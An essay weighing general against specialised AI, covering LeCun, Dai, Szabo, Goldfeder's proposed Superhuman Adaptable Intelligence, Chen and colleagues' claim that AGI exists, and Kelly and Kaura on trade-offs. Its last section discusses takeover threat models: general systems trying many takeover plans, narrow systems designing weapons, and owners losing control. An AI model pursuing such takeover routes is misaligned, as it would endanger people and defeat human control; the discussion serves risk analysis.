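One factual disagreement is about how well a learner like the human brain can cope, in a realistic amount of time, with useful tasks far from those it evolved for. LeCun's example of chess suggests it does badly, while Dai's example of chemical engineering suggests it does well. Each is a single task chosen to make a point. A fair test would need a broad sample of useful tasks, including some that no human has tried, and nobody has such a sample.

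They also disagree about how to build such machines. LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, because a system must be able to predict the consequences of its actions in the physical world and plan accordingly. He wants it to predict in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, much as a physicist predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Google DeepMind is more confident that it is approaching AGI. Its co-founder Shane Legg said in December 2025 that a minimal version could arrive as early as 2028.

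### The case against AGI as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They say a good definition of AGI must be achievable, consistent with its name and measurable, and that each popular definition fails to meet at least one of these criteria.

| Definition of AGI or intelligence | Objection |
|---|---|
| Achieving goals in a wide range of environments (Legg and Hutter) | Impossible, because the range includes every computable environment |
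| Doing pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do (Hassabis) | Not truly general, because it covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not measurable, because the list of tasks keeps growing |

In ordinary use, "general" doesn't mean unlimited, since a general hospital treats only people and sends some of them elsewhere. The objection to Hassabis's definition assumes that the word has to mean unlimited. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that words matter when they set the direction of a whole field, and that people who think of humans as general end up trying to imitate them. This is a good reason not to aim at imitating humans, but it does much less to justify giving up on breadth.

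Their main argument for specialisation is that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. This assumes that a system must handle infinitely many tasks, which no customer needs, and that work on one task does not help with the others. In the multilingual experiments, however, one larger model matched four separate ones with slightly less total computation.

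Goldfeder and colleagues sum up their position by saying that the same AI should not fold both our proteins and our laundry. They think it highly unlikely that a system trained to do both would beat a specialist at either, except if it specialises internally, for instance by sending each task to a different part of its network. This exception gives defenders of general systems most of what they want, because the owner would still have one machine that does both jobs. It also makes the claim hard to refute, since one could say that any generalist that beat a specialist must have specialised internally.

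In the protein results from November 2026, general models were ahead on some design tests but weak at the task AlphaFold was built for. LeCun himself hopes for less specialised models in science. He told Manyika that researchers might train one generic model on data from many sources and then adjust it with the small amount of data from a particular experiment.

### Is fast adaptation different from generality?

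Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system with SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks humans can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

How soon a system can start work matters in competition. Suppose engineers need 50 days to build a specialist that does 100 units of work a day, while an adaptable system needs 5 days to learn the job and then does 90 units a day. If the job lasts 100 days, the specialist does 5,000 units and the adaptable system does 8,550. The specialist does more in total only if the job lasts more than 455 days.

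However, the proposal is mostly a new name for what others call generality. Many people already count the ability to learn new tasks as part of general intelligence. In Majumdar's formula, the budget limits the time and the number of trials an agent gets, so an agent has SAI if it scores well on useful tasks with a small budget. Goldfeder and colleagues say the closest existing definition comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks. The main differences are that they refuse to call this general and don't use humans as the benchmark. I expect almost anyone who uses the term AGI would apply it to a machine that could learn to beat people at everything they do.

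Speed alone is also not enough to define the goal. Suppose one system can learn 60 of 100 useful tasks in 10 hours each, but can never learn the other 40. Another system can learn all 100 in 20 hours each. The first is faster on every task that both can learn, but the second is clearly more adaptable. To compare them, somebody has to decide which tasks to include and how much each one counts. Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks with "utility" but don't define that word. Their goal therefore has the same problem they found in OpenAI's definition, that nobody can list all the tasks. Testing a sample of tasks would help SAI and OpenAI's definition equally.

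Although the paper's title is a call to embrace specialisation, SAI is closer to Dai's position than to Szabo's. Szabo predicted that a general learner would lose to many separate specialised programs. A system with SAI is a learner that can become whichever specialist is needed, and Dai explained the success of humans by this same ability.

LeCun denies that today's language models have this ability. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he thinks that people show real intelligence by solving new problems without prior training, not by accumulating knowledge or skills. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that language models can now do some of this, though learning a trade requires much more than working out the rules of a small puzzle.

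### The claim that AGI is already here

In the same month as the paper on SAI, *Nature* published a comment piece that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they look for both breadth (ability in many subjects) and depth (strong performance in each).

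Chen and colleagues first remove requirements that no human could meet, such as being perfect or able to do everything. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and nobody thinks this makes them less intelligent. A general intelligence also need not work the way a brain does. They then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one test, people judged the model GPT-4.5 to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an Olympiad and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. In February 2026 they judged that the best models had reached the first two levels.

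Chen and colleagues disagree most clearly with Goldfeder and colleagues about whether the speed of learning matters. Critics often object that language models need vastly more examples than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They therefore don't count slow learning against a system's intelligence, whereas LeCun defines intelligence as the speed of learning. The same model could pass one test and fail the other even if both sides agreed on what it can do.

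Each view of the contest between generalists and specialists is right about a different kind of work. If a task stays the same for years, an employer cares how well the system does it and hardly cares how long it took to learn. Slow learning is a serious disadvantage, however, when the task is new or keeps changing.

Chen and colleagues don't answer LeCun's doubts that human intelligence is general. They call the view that nobody has general intelligence coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Chen states their conclusion conditionally, saying that language models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do.

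Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous were unconvinced. Tim Maudlin objected that a gigantic table listing a reply to every possible message could produce all the right answers without being intelligent. He thinks we should demand more evidence from these systems than from a person, because we know that engineers built them to produce humanlike text. This is a serious objection to the claim that models understand anything, but it matters much less to who wins in the marketplace, because customers pay for what a system does.

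Daniel Story noticed a different problem. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics point out that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, they call the objection biased towards humans. So a model that can't fold laundry could still count as generally intelligent on their account.

### Do nature's trade-offs bind machines?

Long before this dispute, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that superhuman general AI is a myth. He says that "all things made or born" face trade-offs, so no design can be the best in every respect. He compares a mind that does everything to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs passably and none very well. He also points out that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, although machines as a group can.

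The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a similar argument, and the blogger Kaura replied to both of them in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that many of the limits on human intelligence come from having a body. A bigger brain would use more energy and produce more heat, and a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Neurons can't shrink much further, because very small ones fire at random. Signals also travel slowly along nerve fibres, so a much larger brain would take longer to think. None of these limits applies to a computer in the same form, and a computer doesn't need to spend effort attracting a mate or fighting disease.

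Hoel cited savants, people with one extraordinary talent and serious difficulties elsewhere, as evidence that mental skills trade off against each other. Kaura answers that in most people these skills go together, and that some savants function perfectly well. The correlation between skills is weak evidence against a trade-off, since it describes differences between people, not what the best possible design could do. A better argument is that a machine could switch between ways of thinking as the task required, so a trade-off between them need not be permanent.

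A trade-off between skills can prevent a general machine from being the best at every skill, but the machine can still outperform people at all of them. Suppose a person scores 5 on each of two skills, and engineers can build a machine with any two scores that add up to 20. A general machine could score 10 on both skills, twice the person's score on each. A specialised machine that scores 18 and 2 would beat the general machine at the first skill.

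Kelly's rule is therefore compatible with machines that surpass people at everything, and Kaura is right that biology gives us no reason to think people are near the limit. But Kaura's reply is much weaker against Szabo, who compared general machines with specialised ones. Computers also have limits. Larger models cost more to run, and a reader of Kaura's essay pointed out that no amount of intelligence can extract more information from noisy data than the data contain. These limits apply to specialised machines too, but a specialised machine may need a smaller model to do the same job.

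### Would anyone build a general system?

Kaura predicted that somebody would build general systems even if specialised ones were cheaper to run, because people have large problems to solve and can't make sense of everything their specialised systems produce. Suppose a hospital has 100 specialised programs, and any two of them may need to exchange information. Connecting each pair directly takes 4,950 interfaces, but connecting each program to one general system takes only 100. The general system could therefore be worth paying for even if every specialised program did its own job better.

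This fits what has happened since. Companies have built general models, sold them for many kinds of work, and let them use specialised tools. The low running costs of specialised programs haven't prevented this, partly because the maker of a general model can recover its training cost from customers in many trades. The outcome would be different if nearly all paid work consisted of stable, well-defined tasks, because specialised programs could then do almost all of it.

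### One field at a time or all at once

Szabo expected machines to replace human skills one by one, so masses of people would never suddenly become obsolete. One of Kaura's readers gave a reason to agree. If intelligence is a single simple method, someone who finds it might quickly overtake everyone else. But if it is a complicated combination of many partly specialised systems, engineers have to improve the parts separately, and whichever parts lag behind will hold back the rest.

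Suppose a job uses ten skills, each taking a tenth of the time. Making one skill ten times faster cuts the total time by only 9 per cent, while making all ten that much faster cuts it by 90 per cent. Improving a general learner could therefore save much more time than improving a specialist, even if the speed-up in each skill were no greater.

People often confuse whether progress is broad with whether it is sudden. Newer language models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything, so their progress has been broader than Szabo expected. It could still come in moderate steps, with each new model a little better at many kinds of work. People would then have more warning than with a sudden jump, but less chance to retrain than if progress were narrow, because the jobs they might move to would be changing too.

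Artificial general intelligence may also affect some fields more than others, even if it is equally capable in all of them. Kelly argues that thinking is only one part of science, because biologists have to wait for cells to grow and physicists need to build colliders. A machine that was equally good at mathematics and medicine could transform mathematics first, since proofs don't require clinical trials.

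### Where the danger lies

Szabo thought the real threat was specialised malware, because a program designed only to break into computers would do so better than a general AI and would exist long before one. He didn't expect machines to displace people as engines had displaced horses, because people, unlike horses, would own the machines. He thought the outcome depended on whether the owners could keep control, which he considered a problem of computer security. In that field, greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker break a mathematically unbreakable code.

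Szabo was right to take narrow software seriously, but his argument relies on cryptography protecting more than it does. An attacker who can't break the encryption may be able to persuade an employee to give away the password, or find a mistake in the surrounding software. These methods draw on several skills at once, so an attacker with more general intelligence could have an advantage.

LeCun is less worried for another reason. He says that intelligence doesn't make something want to dominate, and he expects people to direct AI systems much as a professor directs research students. Even if he is right about the systems, that is little comfort if the person directing them wants to dominate.

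Armstrong ended *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* by suggesting that the most dangerous AI might have "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow skill. One commenter replied that a narrow system can try only one way of taking over, while a general one can search through many. If a narrow system has a single plan with a 20 per cent chance of success, and a general system can try 20 independent plans with a 5 per cent chance each, the general system has about a 64 per cent chance that at least one works. Another commenter answered that extra power stops mattering once a system can kill everyone, and that a narrow system might reach that point by designing viruses or weapons.

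Dai had defended the importance of general intelligence, but he also thought that powerful and dangerous narrow systems may well be easier to build than general ones. He compared Armstrong's example of a mind with extreme social skill to Hitler, who was very good at manipulating people and taking power but stupid about what to do with it. Even a narrow tool becomes dangerous in this way once a person uses it, because the person supplies the general intelligence it lacks. Dai also believed that a good long-term future requires general intelligence, either in machines or in enhanced humans. If so, dangerous narrow systems could arrive before the general intelligence that people need.

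Somebody asked Dai whether a narrow AI could stop all competing AIs. Dai found it hard to imagine one that could do this without also being able to destroy a country's technological infrastructure. He doubted that its makers could keep it from governments or terrorists, and expected an arms race between stronger attacks and stronger defences. Hoel had hoped specialised AIs could outcompete a dangerous general one, but Kaura replied that people wouldn't know in advance which specialised AIs they needed.

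Dai and Szabo agree that narrow software can be very dangerous, but disagree about whether general intelligence can compete with it. Szabo thought the effects would arrive gradually enough for people to deal with each in turn. That depends on how long a defence takes to build compared with an attack, and a general system that writes specialised programs could speed up both.
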